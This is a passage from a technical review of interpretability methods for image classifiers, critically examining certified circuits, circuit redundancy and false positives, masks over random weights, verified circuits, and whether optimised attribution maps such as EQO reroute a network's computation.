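To see why, suppose someone replaces one photograph. That photograph is missing from 60% of the random subsets, so the change can affect at most the other 40%. At worst, a channel's share of selections falls from 0.95 to 0.55, still a majority. With two replacements, only $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of subsets are sure to stay the same, and the share could fall to 0.31.

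Anani and colleagues prove that, within this radius, a majority of subsets would still select each certified channel. This doesn't establish their claim that the certified circuit itself stays unchanged. A channel whose share of subsets fell to 0.55 would miss the threshold of 0.95 and drop out of the circuit, and one just below the threshold could enter.

In practice the circuits were very stable. When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times with new random subsets of the same photographs, circuits for the same class had an average pairwise overlap of 0.973 (the number of channels in both divided by the number in either). This measures only the variation from drawing different subsets. In a harder test, they searched for the circuits again on other image collections, such as blurred photographs or objects in unusual settings, and certified circuits generally changed less than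 ordinary ones.

A larger radius requires more photographs. Guaranteeing $r = 59$ means deleting 99% of them, which leaves an average of half a photograph from a set of 50 and 10 from a set of 1,000. Accuracy fell with 50 photographs, but the certified circuits still beat the ordinary ones with 1,000.

Stability says nothing about faithfulness, however. A method that ignored the photographs and always returned the same channels would be perfectly stable.

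### Overfitting or redundancy

When a circuit changes depending on which photographs are used to find it, Anani and colleagues suspect that the discovery method has overfitted to quirks of those photographs. Visualizations of what each channel responds to support this. For the class "digital watch", the certified channels responded to dials and watch faces, while many of the channels found with only some subsets of the photographs responded to hands and wrists.

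But a misleading cue can also be stable. If nearly all the photographs of tench show the angler's hands, the circuit found on nearly any subset will include the channels that respond to hands. Certification removes cues that matter in only some photographs, whether or not they belong to the object.

Żukowska and colleagues instead take the same kind of variation as a sign that the network is redundant, with several partly different circuits able to do the same job. They ran Vi-CD, which removes connections one at a time, 20 times per class, with a new sample of 128 photographs for each run. Circuits for the same class had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8. If each circuit had 100 connections, two of them would share between 75 and 89. About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Żukowska and colleagues suggest treating discovery methods as producing a distribution over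 plausible circuits.

A small example from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that this is possible even with a perfect discovery method. The network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and combines six components with "exclusive or" ($\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Its output always equals $x_2$. One component passes on $x_2$. Two others compute $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which also combine to give $x_2$. The single component and the pair both reproduce the output on every input, and neither contains an unnecessary component, but they share no components.

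Dropping the components that only some runs select makes sense if the method has overfitted, but it can ruin the circuit if the network is redundant. The earlier network, for example, outputs the larger of two equal signals. If Vi-CD keeps each signal in about half of the runs, a threshold of 0.95 would exclude both and the circuit would output nothing. The method that Anani and colleagues used for ResNet-101 is less prone to this problem because it scores every channel with the rest of the network intact, so it tends to treat equal signals alike.

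Żukowska and colleagues also found that the overlap between runs rose steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128. This suggests that small samples cause some of the variation, although more photographs might also make the choice between two redundant signals more consistent.

An ablation experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose two circuits for "tench" differ in a few connections. The experimenter deletes the connections found only in the first circuit from the intact network and tests it on new photographs, then does the same for those found only in the second circuit, and then for both groups together. Under either explanation, deleting one group should have little effect. Deleting both should lower the tench score if the groups do the same job, but have little effect if they are quirks of the samples.

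### Circuits that beat the full network

Certified circuits were far more accurate than the network they came from. The table gives results for ResNet-101, with each circuit at its most accurate size.

| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
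| OOD-CV, unusual settings, poses or weather | 20% | 73% | 93% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% | 92% | 42% |

The ImageNet row uses the same 50 photographs per class for finding the circuits and for testing them, which gives the circuits some advantage. The other rows use new photographs, so that advantage can't explain the jump from 7% to 94%.

Anani and colleagues' explanation is that pruning removes spurious and competing features. They point out that accuracy rises as circuits grow, because small circuits lack important channels, then falls once they are large enough to include harmful channels.

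A circuit's high accuracy may instead result from the scoring rule, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class. Suppose the full network gives a photograph of a bird a logit of 5 for "bird" and 6 for "aeroplane", and so mislabels it. The bird circuit leaves out most of the channels that support "aeroplane", so that logit falls to 1 and the label becomes correct. On a photograph of a dog, the full network gives "dog" 10 and "bird" 3. If the circuit also lacks the channels for dogs, the "dog" logit might fall to 1, and the circuit would label the dog a bird. A test on bird photographs alone would count the corrected label but miss this new error.

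Accuracy on a fifth collection, ImageNet-O, adds to this suspicion. Its photographs show objects from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so none of the network's labels can be right. Yet the full network scored 81% and the certified circuits 98%. If the "correct" labels are the classes that networks tend to mistake these objects for, the score counts false positives as successes.

Lin and colleagues report an even larger gain on CIFAR-10. They combined GEN-CNP's pathways for individual images into one pathway per class, keeping the neurons that appeared often enough. They tested each pathway on images of its class, and the pathways were 100% accurate, compared with 77.46% for the full AlexNet. Lin and colleagues suggest the pathways leave out noisy neurons that harm the network's predictions.

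But GEN-CNP's pathways for individual images were no more accurate than the full network. Those pathways depend only on the network's activations, whereas the tester has to know that an image shows a bird before choosing the bird pathway, so the choice reveals the correct class. Pathways from guided routing with a random start also reached 100% when Lin and colleagues combined them by class, even though they seemed to contain many neurons the network didn't need. NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad reached about 99% or more. Because such different pathways all get nearly perfect scores, the test can't show which one is right.

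### Counting false positives

A circuit that labels every CIFAR-10 test image "bird" has 100% accuracy on the 1,000 bird images, but it mislabels the other 9,000, so only 10% of its "bird" labels are correct.

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported both kinds of result eight years before *Certified Circuits*. For each class, they kept all the filters in the lower layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, but only 10% of those in the last six convolutional layers. They chose filters that were strongly active on the class and had a large effect on its logit. Without retraining, the ten circuits recognised an average of 98.6% of images of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others. For the bird circuit, the rates were 99% and 10.9%.

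| Circuit for "bird" | Birds accepted (of 1,000) | Others accepted (of 9,000) | Correct among accepted | Accuracy on "bird or not" | Mean accuracy on birds and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Accepts nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 90% | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues | 990 | 981 | 50% | 90% | 94% |

The circuit can clearly tell birds from other things, since its mean accuracy on the two groups is 94%. Yet only half of the images it accepts are birds. A full network with 90% accuracy would make 1,000 mistakes on the 10,000 images. Each mistake is a false positive for one class, so each class would have 100 on average, about a tenth as many as this circuit has. The problem grows with the number of classes. ImageNet has 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per class, so a circuit with the same false positive rate would wrongly accept more than 5,000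 of them.

Anani and colleagues do not report false positives for their circuits, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes with an increase in them. Andrade and Konkle's measure for AlexNet does penalise false positives. On that measure, their first circuits were less accurate than the full network, and a later version was only slightly more accurate. The networks and methods differ, but the much larger gains on ResNet-101 probably depend on testing each circuit only on its own class.

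Żukowska and colleagues partly tested for this problem in OpenCLIP by combining the circuits for two classes and classifying photographs of both. A combined circuit that always predicted the same class would be right on only half of a balanced set. They report that the combined circuits distinguished the classes without further training. But each one includes the circuit for the correct class, so the experiment doesn't show what a tench circuit alone would output for a photograph of a church.

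For birds, the hardest false positives would come from similar species. Circuits for ImageNet's two corgi breeds shared many more connections with each other than with circuits for unrelated classes. Circuits made to distinguish two classes also consisted mostly of connections found in both classes' individual circuits. A circuit for one sparrow species could therefore be accurate on that species and still accept most other sparrow species.

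Anani and colleagues could easily test their explanation on the digital watch by running the watch circuit and the full network on bare wrists, round objects such as compasses, and a random sample of other classes. If pruning has removed a spurious cue, the circuit should label bare wrists "digital watch" less often than the full network does, without making more mistakes on the other images. If pruning has mainly removed the competing classes, the circuit should produce more false positives than the full network on almost every kind of image.

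### Good masks over random weights

A circuit that passes these tests may still perform a computation that the original network never did. An experiment with untrained networks shows that selecting parts of a network is a powerful way to train it.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave every weight in a random network a score and trained only the scores, leaving the weights unchanged. At each training step they used only the highest-scoring share of weights in each layer, then adjusted the scores to reduce the classification error. They also updated the scores of unused weights, so those weights could return later.

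An earlier method found masks that gave random networks 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Ramanujan and colleagues later found masks with which random networks could perform as well as fully trained ones on CIFAR-10, if the networks were deep and wide enough. On ImageNet, a masked random wide ResNet-50 matched a trained ResNet-34 while using fewer weights.

They explain this by the number of possible masks. If a random subnetwork has probability $q$ of working well enough and there are $S$ subnetworks, the chance that none works is roughly $(1-q)^S$. Just 30 weights allow $2^{30}$ masks, more than a billion. If one mask in a million worked, we would expect about a thousand working masks. This is only a rough guide because masks that share most of their weights are not independent, but real networks have millions of weights and therefore far more masks.

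A masked random network can pass a sufficiency test even though the network could do nothing useful before the search. High accuracy therefore isn't proof that the intact network already used the circuit. The search has much less freedom with class circuits. Anani and colleagues choose among 3,840 channels using 50 photographs, while Ramanujan and colleagues chose among millions of weights using a whole training set. But a class circuit has an easier target if the tester scores it only on its own class. A mask over a random network could then reach 100% by making "bird" the largest logit for every picture.

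A useful control would be to run the same discovery method on a network with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for attribution maps. If the resulting circuits score nearly as well, the score is weak evidence about what the trained network learned. Measuring how much accuracy drops when the circuit is deleted from the intact network also helps guard against this problem, because an untrained network is already near chance and deletion can't lower its accuracy much.

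Pruning can also produce misleading circuits in trained networks. In a small language model with mostly zero weights, it found a circuit for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes. The larger size hints that something is wrong, but this would be easy to miss without the sensible task for comparison.

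In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two people in a sentence. It was right 81% of the time when both had the same gender. Pruning used only sentences in which the genders differed, where choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person also gives the right answer. Many of the circuits got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong, so they evidently relied on this shortcut, unlike the full model. Some nodes also responded to different names in the circuit than in the full model, so their role had changed, as it does when a dead neuron is revived.

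### Circuits with a proof

Testing a circuit on every input in a range, instead of on a sample, can rule out some of these accidents. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does this with neural network verification, in which a program calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output. The researchers place the network and a copy of the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and use the program to try to prove that their logits never differ by more than a set tolerance for any input within a small distance of the original images.

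The search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds. The components are neurons for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The table compares the results with those of the same search using sampled images instead of a proof.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the range | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
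|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |

Every circuit found with proofs holds throughout the range by construction, and needs only a few more components than one found without them. This test is much stricter than accuracy on one class, because the circuit has to reproduce the network's logits even when the network is wrong.

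It can still accept the wrong pathway. In the four-neuron network used earlier to explain pruning, the pathway $\{a_1, b_2\}$ gives the same output as the full network for every input $x$ when the other neurons are set to zero, although $b_2$ is always inactive in the full network.

A second guarantee can catch this error. Instead of fixing the ablated neurons at zero, the researchers let them take any values that they would have on some input $z$ in a range. In the four-neuron network, let $x = 1$ and let $z$ vary from 0 to 1. The correct pathway, $\{a_1, b_1\}$, still outputs 1 for every $z$. With $\{a_1, b_2\}$, the ablated neurons $a_2$ and $b_1$ both take the value $z$, so the output is

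$$z + \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2z).$$

At $z = 0$ and $z = 1$ this equals 1, but at $z = 0.5$ it falls to 0.5. The proof fails for any tolerance below 0.5. Checking only a narrow range around $z = 1$ would miss this drop, so the choice of range can determine whether the proof succeeds.

On CIFAR-10, only 46.4% of the circuits found with zero ablation and 33.3% of those found with mean ablation met this second guarantee. The circuits found with proofs were about the same size, at roughly 65 filters, but each took an average of 90 minutes to find.

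Time is the main obstacle to using these methods on ordinary classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that current verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Removing components one by one also takes a separate proof for each, so a ResNet-101 with 3,840 channels would need 3,840 proofs on a far larger network. A binary search would need about 12, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one component it needs.

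## Whether an attribution map relies on the network's original pathway

A masked photograph can keep its class score even if the network processes it through different channels, much as a pruned network can keep its output partly by using neurons that were silent before pruning. Suppose a map ranks a scatter of dots highest in a photograph of a junco, and the network gives "junco" a high probability when shown only those dots. The network may be recognising fragments of the bird, or the dots may be exciting channels that the original photograph barely used. The second case is *rerouting*. An insertion score can't be used to detect rerouting because the score depends only on the network's output. Zhang and McMillan built a method that maximises the insertion score directly, then examined what happened inside the network.

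### Searching for the highest insertion score

Their optimiser, *Unconstrained EQO* (ensemble quantile optimisation), learns five masks for a single photograph while the classifier stays fixed. The masks keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. In the mask that replaces a share $q$ of them, each pixel $p$ has a value $\alpha_q[p]$ between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept). Values in between blend the photograph $x$ with a reference image $R$:

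$$\tilde x_q = \alpha_q \odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot R.$$

For each mask, EQO takes 100 gradient steps to minimise

$$-S_c(\tilde x_q) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_p \alpha_q[p] - (1-q)N\Big|,$$

where $S_c$ is the class logit and $N$ the number of pixels. The first term rewards a high logit, and the second keeps the mask close to its assigned size. EQO starts with the smallest mask and requires each larger one to contain it, because the insertion test only ever adds pixels. The final map is the average of the five masks, so a pixel kept in all of them gets 1 and a pixel that appears only in the largest gets 0.2.

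As mentioned earlier, EQO had the best insertion score (0.849) and the worst deletion score (0.207) on ImageNet with ResNet50. The pixels it highlighted were enough on their own to produce a high class score, yet removing them from the photograph lowered that score relatively little. Rerouting would explain this, since the original evidence would still be present in the other pixels, but so would redundancy, as in the photograph with two sparrows.

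EQO's maps look suspicious because the pixels they rank highest form a fine speckle. Zhang and McMillan took the top 20% of pixels in each of 100 maps for VGG16 and found that the largest connected patch contained an average of 2.4% of them. A speckled map may still be faithful, so they ran three checks on the network's internals.

### Switching off the original support

The first check finds the channels that supported the prediction on the unaltered ("clean") photograph. It works in the last block of feature channels, which has 512 channels in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50. A greedy search sets one channel to zero at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the class probability most, and stops once the probability is at most half its original value. The experimenters then repeat the insertion test with those channels switched off and compute

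$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score of the intact network}}.$$

A high $\rho$ means that most of the score remains without the channels that supported the original prediction. For example, suppose a network gives a junco a probability of 0.90, and the search stops when the probability reaches 0.43.

| Share of pixels restored | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
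|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map, intact network | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary map, channels off | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Optimised map, intact network | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Optimised map, channels off | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

The ordinary map has a $\rho$ of $0.25/0.63 = 0.40$ and the optimised map $0.71/0.89 = 0.80$. In the last step the whole photograph is visible, so both maps keep the same share of the probability, $0.43/0.90 = 0.48$. A $\rho$ far above 0.48 therefore means that the network relies on these channels much less for the masked images than for the photograph.

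On 3,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50, EQO's $\rho$ was 0.822. The other methods in the main table had values between 0.38 and 0.46, including Grad-CAM at 0.433 and RISE at 0.382. On VGG16, EQO's $\rho$ was 0.793 and Grad-CAM's was 0.388.

As a control, Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels in VGG16. This left $\rho$ at about 0.995 for the other methods and 1.001 for EQO, so the number of missing channels can't explain the drop. But as with Granular Concept Circuits, random channels are a lenient control because some may be inactive. Channels matched for activity would be a stricter one.

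A large $\rho$ doesn't prove that the score came through different channels, because the test uses probabilities and EQO maximises the logit. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the clean photograph a logit lead of 2.2, or a probability of 0.90. Removing the supporting channels lowers the lead by 2.4, and the probability falls to 0.45. If an optimised mask excites the *same* channels and others until the lead is 8, losing 2.4 still leaves a lead of 5.6 and a probability above 0.99. Nearly 100% of the probability survives, although the removed channels contributed as much to the lead as before. Repeating the test with logits would help distinguish rerouting from an exaggerated response.

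### Comparing activations and starting from black

The second check compares each layer's activations on the masked images with those on the clean photograph, using two measures. *Mean squared error* grows with any difference. *Cosine similarity* compares only the pattern of activations and ignores their overall strength. If three channels have clean activations of 2, 0 and 1, a masked image that doubles them to 4, 0 and 2 has an error of 1.67 and a cosine of 1. An image that produces 2, 2 and 0 has the same error but a cosine of 0.63, because an inactive channel has become active and an active one has become inactive.

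| Last block of ResNet50, ImageNet | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 1.494 | 0.592 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.505 | 0.701 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.588 | 0.654 | 0.382 |
| Input gradient | 0.736 | 0.546 | 0.350 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.817 | 0.485 | 0.335 |

EQO has by far the largest error, but the two gradient methods have lower cosine similarity, which means their masked images distort the pattern of activations more. Yet the gradient methods have the lowest values of $\rho$, so a dissimilar pattern is a poor sign of rerouting by itself. EQO's very large error and intermediate cosine similarity suggest that many of its activations are too strong, which strengthens the objection about exaggerated responses.

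The third check replaces the photograph with an all-black image. The optimiser tries to make the network predict each ImageNet class in turn, except the one it already predicts. This gives 999 attempts per network, and an attempt succeeds if the requested class becomes the top prediction. Unconstrained EQO succeeded for 97.1% of the targets on ResNet50. A black image contains no bird, so a method that finds "evidence" for a junco in it must have created that evidence.

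The optimiser could draw a pattern on the black image by choosing which pixels to replace with grey, the network's zero value. This shows that the masks are flexible enough to produce a prediction by themselves, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.849 on real photographs came about this way.

### Filtering the gradients

The black-image test comes from Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their method, FGVis, also optimises a mask for every pixel, and without a safeguard it could produce an explanation for "limousine" from a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. To prevent this, they let the explanation activate a neuron only if the original image also activated it, and no more strongly. If neurons indicate features, the explanation can contain only features present in the same place in the photograph.

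Zhang and McMillan apply a similar idea in *ClipGrad*, which filters the gradients that EQO uses to adjust its masks. Let $h$ be a neuron's clean activation, $\tilde h$ its activation on the masked image and $\gamma$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde h$. A negative gradient means that a stronger activation would lower the loss. The stricter of the two main variants, *Value Matching* (VM), uses

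$$\tilde\gamma = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \gamma \le 0 \text{ and } \tilde h > h,\\ 0 & \text{if } \gamma > 0 \text{ and } \tilde h \le h,\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

VM cancels only the gradients that would push a neuron's activation further from its clean value. If the clean value is 2, the optimiser can only raise an activation of 1.5 and only lower one of 2.5. The FGVis rule cancels every gradient once a neuron leaves its allowed range, including those that would bring it back.

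*Inactivated Binary Matching* (IBM) sets the gradient to zero only if $\gamma \le 0$ and $h \le 0$. This stops the optimiser from pushing neurons that were inactive on the photograph to activate, while still allowing the activations of active neurons to increase or decrease.

VM can be derived from an ordinary penalty on changed activations. Zhang and McMillan weight each neuron's deviation by $|\gamma|$, so the total gradient becomes

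$$\gamma + |\gamma|\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde h - h).$$

Suppose $\gamma = -3$. If the activation is above its clean value, the total gradient is $-3 + 3 = 0$. If it is below, the total is $-3 - 3 = -6$, twice the original gradient, which halving the learning rate can offset. This gives the VM rule without penalty weights to tune for each layer.

Neither variant holds the activations fixed. A mask that changes one neuron usually changes others, and an inactive neuron may become active as a side effect even if its own gradient is blocked. On ResNet50, VM raised the cosine similarity in the last block from 0.592 to 0.758, still well below 1.

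### What the filter costs

The table gives insertion, deletion and $\rho$ in that order. The main results don't include $\rho$ for CUB with ResNet50.

| Dataset and network | Unconstrained EQO | With IBM | With VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.849 / 0.207 / 0.822 | 0.626 / 0.093 / 0.458 | 0.590 / 0.121 / 0.422 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.729 / 0.185 / 0.793 | 0.566 / 0.081 / 0.423 | 0.512 / 0.117 / 0.360 |
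| CUB, ResNet50 | 0.772 / 0.112 / – | 0.647 / 0.044 / – | 0.634 / 0.054 / – |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.778 / 0.095 / 0.736 | 0.753 / 0.051 / 0.459 | 0.724 / 0.072 / 0.410 |

Both filters lower the insertion score, improve the deletion score and reduce $\rho$ to roughly the level of ordinary methods. IBM has better insertion and deletion scores than VM on every network, and its insertion scores also exceed those of the standard methods. VM depends more on the original channels than IBM does and gives more stable maps. When Zhang and McMillan changed the random colours used during optimisation, the top fifths of two VM maps overlapped by 0.913 on average, compared with 0.842 for IBM.

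On CUB with VGG16, EQO's insertion score is only 0.025 higher than IBM's, but its $\rho$ is much higher. On these bird images, a map can therefore depend far less on the original channels without having a suspicious insertion score.

The gap between EQO and VM also doesn't depend on a single reference value. On 500 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, it was 0.194 when both the optimiser and the test used zeros, and 0.260 when both used blur. But the gap doesn't measure how much of EQO's score was spurious, because a filter this strict may also block changes that a faithful mask would need.

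On black images, VM succeeded for at most 0.1% of the targets on four ReLU networks, and IBM for at most 0.4%. These low rates are close to what the rules are designed to guarantee, so they are weak evidence that the rules' maps of real photographs are right. *Activated Value Matching* (AVM) is a one-sided variant that prevents activations from falling below their clean values but lets them rise. On ResNet50, it matched the clean activations in the last block best of all and succeeded on only 0.1% of black-image targets, but on VGG16 it succeeded on 95.2%. A filter that closely matches clean activations on one network can therefore behave very differently on another.

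### Where the diagnosis is weaker

The value of $\rho$ depends on where the channels are and when the search stops. Zhang and McMillan varied both, using VGG16 and 1,000 images. Each percentage is the share of the original probability at which the search stopped.

| Method | Middle layer: 25% | 50% | 75% | Last layer: 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.460 | 0.602 | 0.246 | 0.390 | 0.522 |
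| EQO with VM | 0.244 | 0.407 | 0.576 | 0.209 | 0.361 | 0.511 |
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.820 | 0.867 | 0.906 | 0.726 | 0.799 | 0.852 |

EQO is far above the other methods in every column, so the gap doesn't depend on one setting. But Grad-CAM's $\rho$ ranges from 0.246 to 0.602, so a single $\rho$ is meaningless without its layer and stopping point. Small differences between ordinary methods don't establish differences in faithfulness.

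Setting the channels to zero also brings all the problems of zero ablation. Zhang and McMillan chose zeros because average values could add feature-like signals and sometimes pushed $\rho$ above 1. That is a practical reason, but it leaves open how much the exact values of $\rho$ reflect damage caused by the zeros.

The central pattern also held for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network with smooth activation functions. EQO had an insertion score of 0.791 and a $\rho$ of 0.865, compared with 0.588 and 0.553 for Grad-CAM. EQO also succeeded with every target on the black image.

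The evidence on the transformer DeiT-Small is weaker. For this model, the experimenters masked patch tokens, the network's representations of image patches, instead of channels. They applied VM to the attention modules' outputs in all 12 blocks.

| Method on DeiT-Small | Token version of $\rho$ | Mean squared error, last attention module | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.453 | 0.260 | 0.826 |
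| EQO with VM | 0.397 | 0.116 | 0.918 |
| AttnLRP | 0.467 | 0.193 | 0.861 |
| SLOC | 0.462 | 0.189 | 0.858 |
| LeGrad | 0.370 | 0.186 | 0.860 |

VM lowers the token version of $\rho$ by 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.083). But AttnLRP and SLOC, two attribution methods that don't use EQO, score slightly higher than EQO, so the token test barely separates the methods. One reason may be that tokens correspond to places in the image rather than to kinds of feature, as channels do, so masking them partly repeats the test of where the evidence is. Zhang and McMillan therefore base their argument for the transformer on the black-image test and the activations. The activation result favours VM almost by design, because it is measured on one of the outputs that VM constrains.

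EQO does not test ROAD-style filling, which could change its result in either direction. Filling might erase the artificial contrast between dots and background, or it might turn a scattered 10% of the pixels into a blurred but recognisable bird.

EQO was designed to exploit the score, so it doesn't show that ordinary attribution methods reroute the network's computation. Other methods trained on the score, such as AHA, are natural candidates for the same checks. Schinagl and colleagues also send gradients back through the classifier during training, but they restrict the shape of the masks instead of the internal activations. Coarse mask regions prevent speckle, but a patch of an allowed shape could still excite the wrong channels.

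### Whether changed activations are a fault

Masking part of a photograph changes the network's activations, and some of those changes are intended. If a classifier recognises a cow without using the grass, hiding the grass should silence the channels that respond to it. A method that required the activations to match those from the unmasked image would have to keep the grass. Hiding a feature can also activate a neuron that the feature had suppressed. This activation is a normal response to the masked image, even though the neuron took no part in the original prediction. IBM would discourage a mask from using it.

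Grant and colleagues call a change to a layer's incoming activations harmless to its computation if the layer's weights turn the change into zero. With weights of 1 and −1, for example, adding 3 to both activations leaves their weighted sum unchanged, although the mean squared error rises by 9. They also prove that combining values from natural activations can produce an activation outside the natural range. Suppose all natural activations of two neurons lie within a distance $r$ of a class average. One image deviates from the average by $(r, 0)$ and another by $(0, r)$. Taking the first neuron's value from the first image and the second's from the other gives a deviation of $(r, r)$, which is outside the natural range because its distance from the average is about $1.41r$.

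A better test would check whether the unusual activations cause the output. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to create a case with known answers. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test sentence but could produce the expected answer when an experimenter altered the model's internal state. Switching a pathway off then showed which successful interventions had depended on it.

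Distance from natural activations was a poor way to tell successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. Liu and Chen report how often a measure gives a higher score to a planted-pathway success than to a genuine one, where guessing would give 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distances at the point of intervention scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the planted-pathway successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A distance measured in later layers, which is more like Zhang and McMillan's method, ranged from below 0.5 to above 0.9.

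The paper's test limits each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

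The equivalent for a masked junco would be to limit each channel to the values it takes on ordinary photographs of juncos. This would allow normal variation between photographs, which VM treats as a departure, while still preventing EQO from raising the score with extreme activations. An optimiser could evade the limit by combining ordinary values in unnatural ways.

Optimisation itself seems to be a large part of the problem. When Liu and Chen trained an intervention on models that contained the easily detectable pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. This agrees with the contrast between EQO and the standard methods, although the pathways were planted to be found. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range.

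### Matching activations from the start

Another way to discourage rerouting is to make similar activations part of the explanation's definition. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, train a small network from scratch for each photograph to produce a mask of zeros and ones. Its loss has three groups of terms:

- The first group penalises differences between the masked and the original image, in the activations of several layers as well as in the class probabilities.
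- The second favours masks that are small, sharp and compact.
- The third requires the same prediction when random noise fills the hidden area.

Matching alone doesn't give a useful explanation. When Suhail and colleagues left out the other loss terms, the mask grew to cover nearly the whole image, as expected, because the complete photograph matches its own activations perfectly. The size of the mask therefore depends on how heavily the loss penalises area. If a mask covering 5% of the image has a matching loss of 0.4 and the full image has a matching loss of zero, their total losses with an area weight $\lambda$ are $0.4 + 0.05\lambda$ and $\lambda$. The small mask has the lower total only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.42.

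In the published examples, the area weight was 5.3 for a jackfruit and 80 for a window shade, and the activation weight also varied between images. Someone who adjusts these weights for each image can considerably influence how the explanation looks. ClipGrad has no such weight for matching, but its user still has to choose among VM, IBM and the other variants.

The small masks also fail to reproduce the network's output. For a photograph of an Entlebucher dog, keeping about 5% of the pixels raised ResNet-18's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. For a Granny Smith apple, a ConvNeXt's confidence rose from 0.10 to 0.62. Suhail and colleagues say the first increase came from removing irrelevant background. But if the background had been lowering the score, it was relevant to the original prediction, and a mask that omits it shows only the evidence for the class. The masked image could also have triggered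 a response in the network that the original photograph did not. Measuring $\rho$ for these masks would be a first step toward distinguishing these two explanations.

EXP-CAM then reads a circuit off the masked image. In each layer it keeps the channels with the most activation energy, $E_c = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_{c,i,j}^2}$, and scores the connection from channel $s$ to channel $d$ as

$$w_{s\to d} = \|W_{d,s}\|_1\,E_s,$$

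the total absolute weight between them times the source's energy. Absolute values hide the sign, so a connection that suppresses the next channel can look as important as one that excites it. A second version uses gradients as well. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation and Circuit Discovery* (2025), a conference abstract on the same approach, describes the resulting circuits as sufficient for the classifier's decisions. But the comparisons in *EXP-CAM* consist of individual images, with no insertion or deletion benchmark and no ablation to test whether the circuits are sufficient or necessary.
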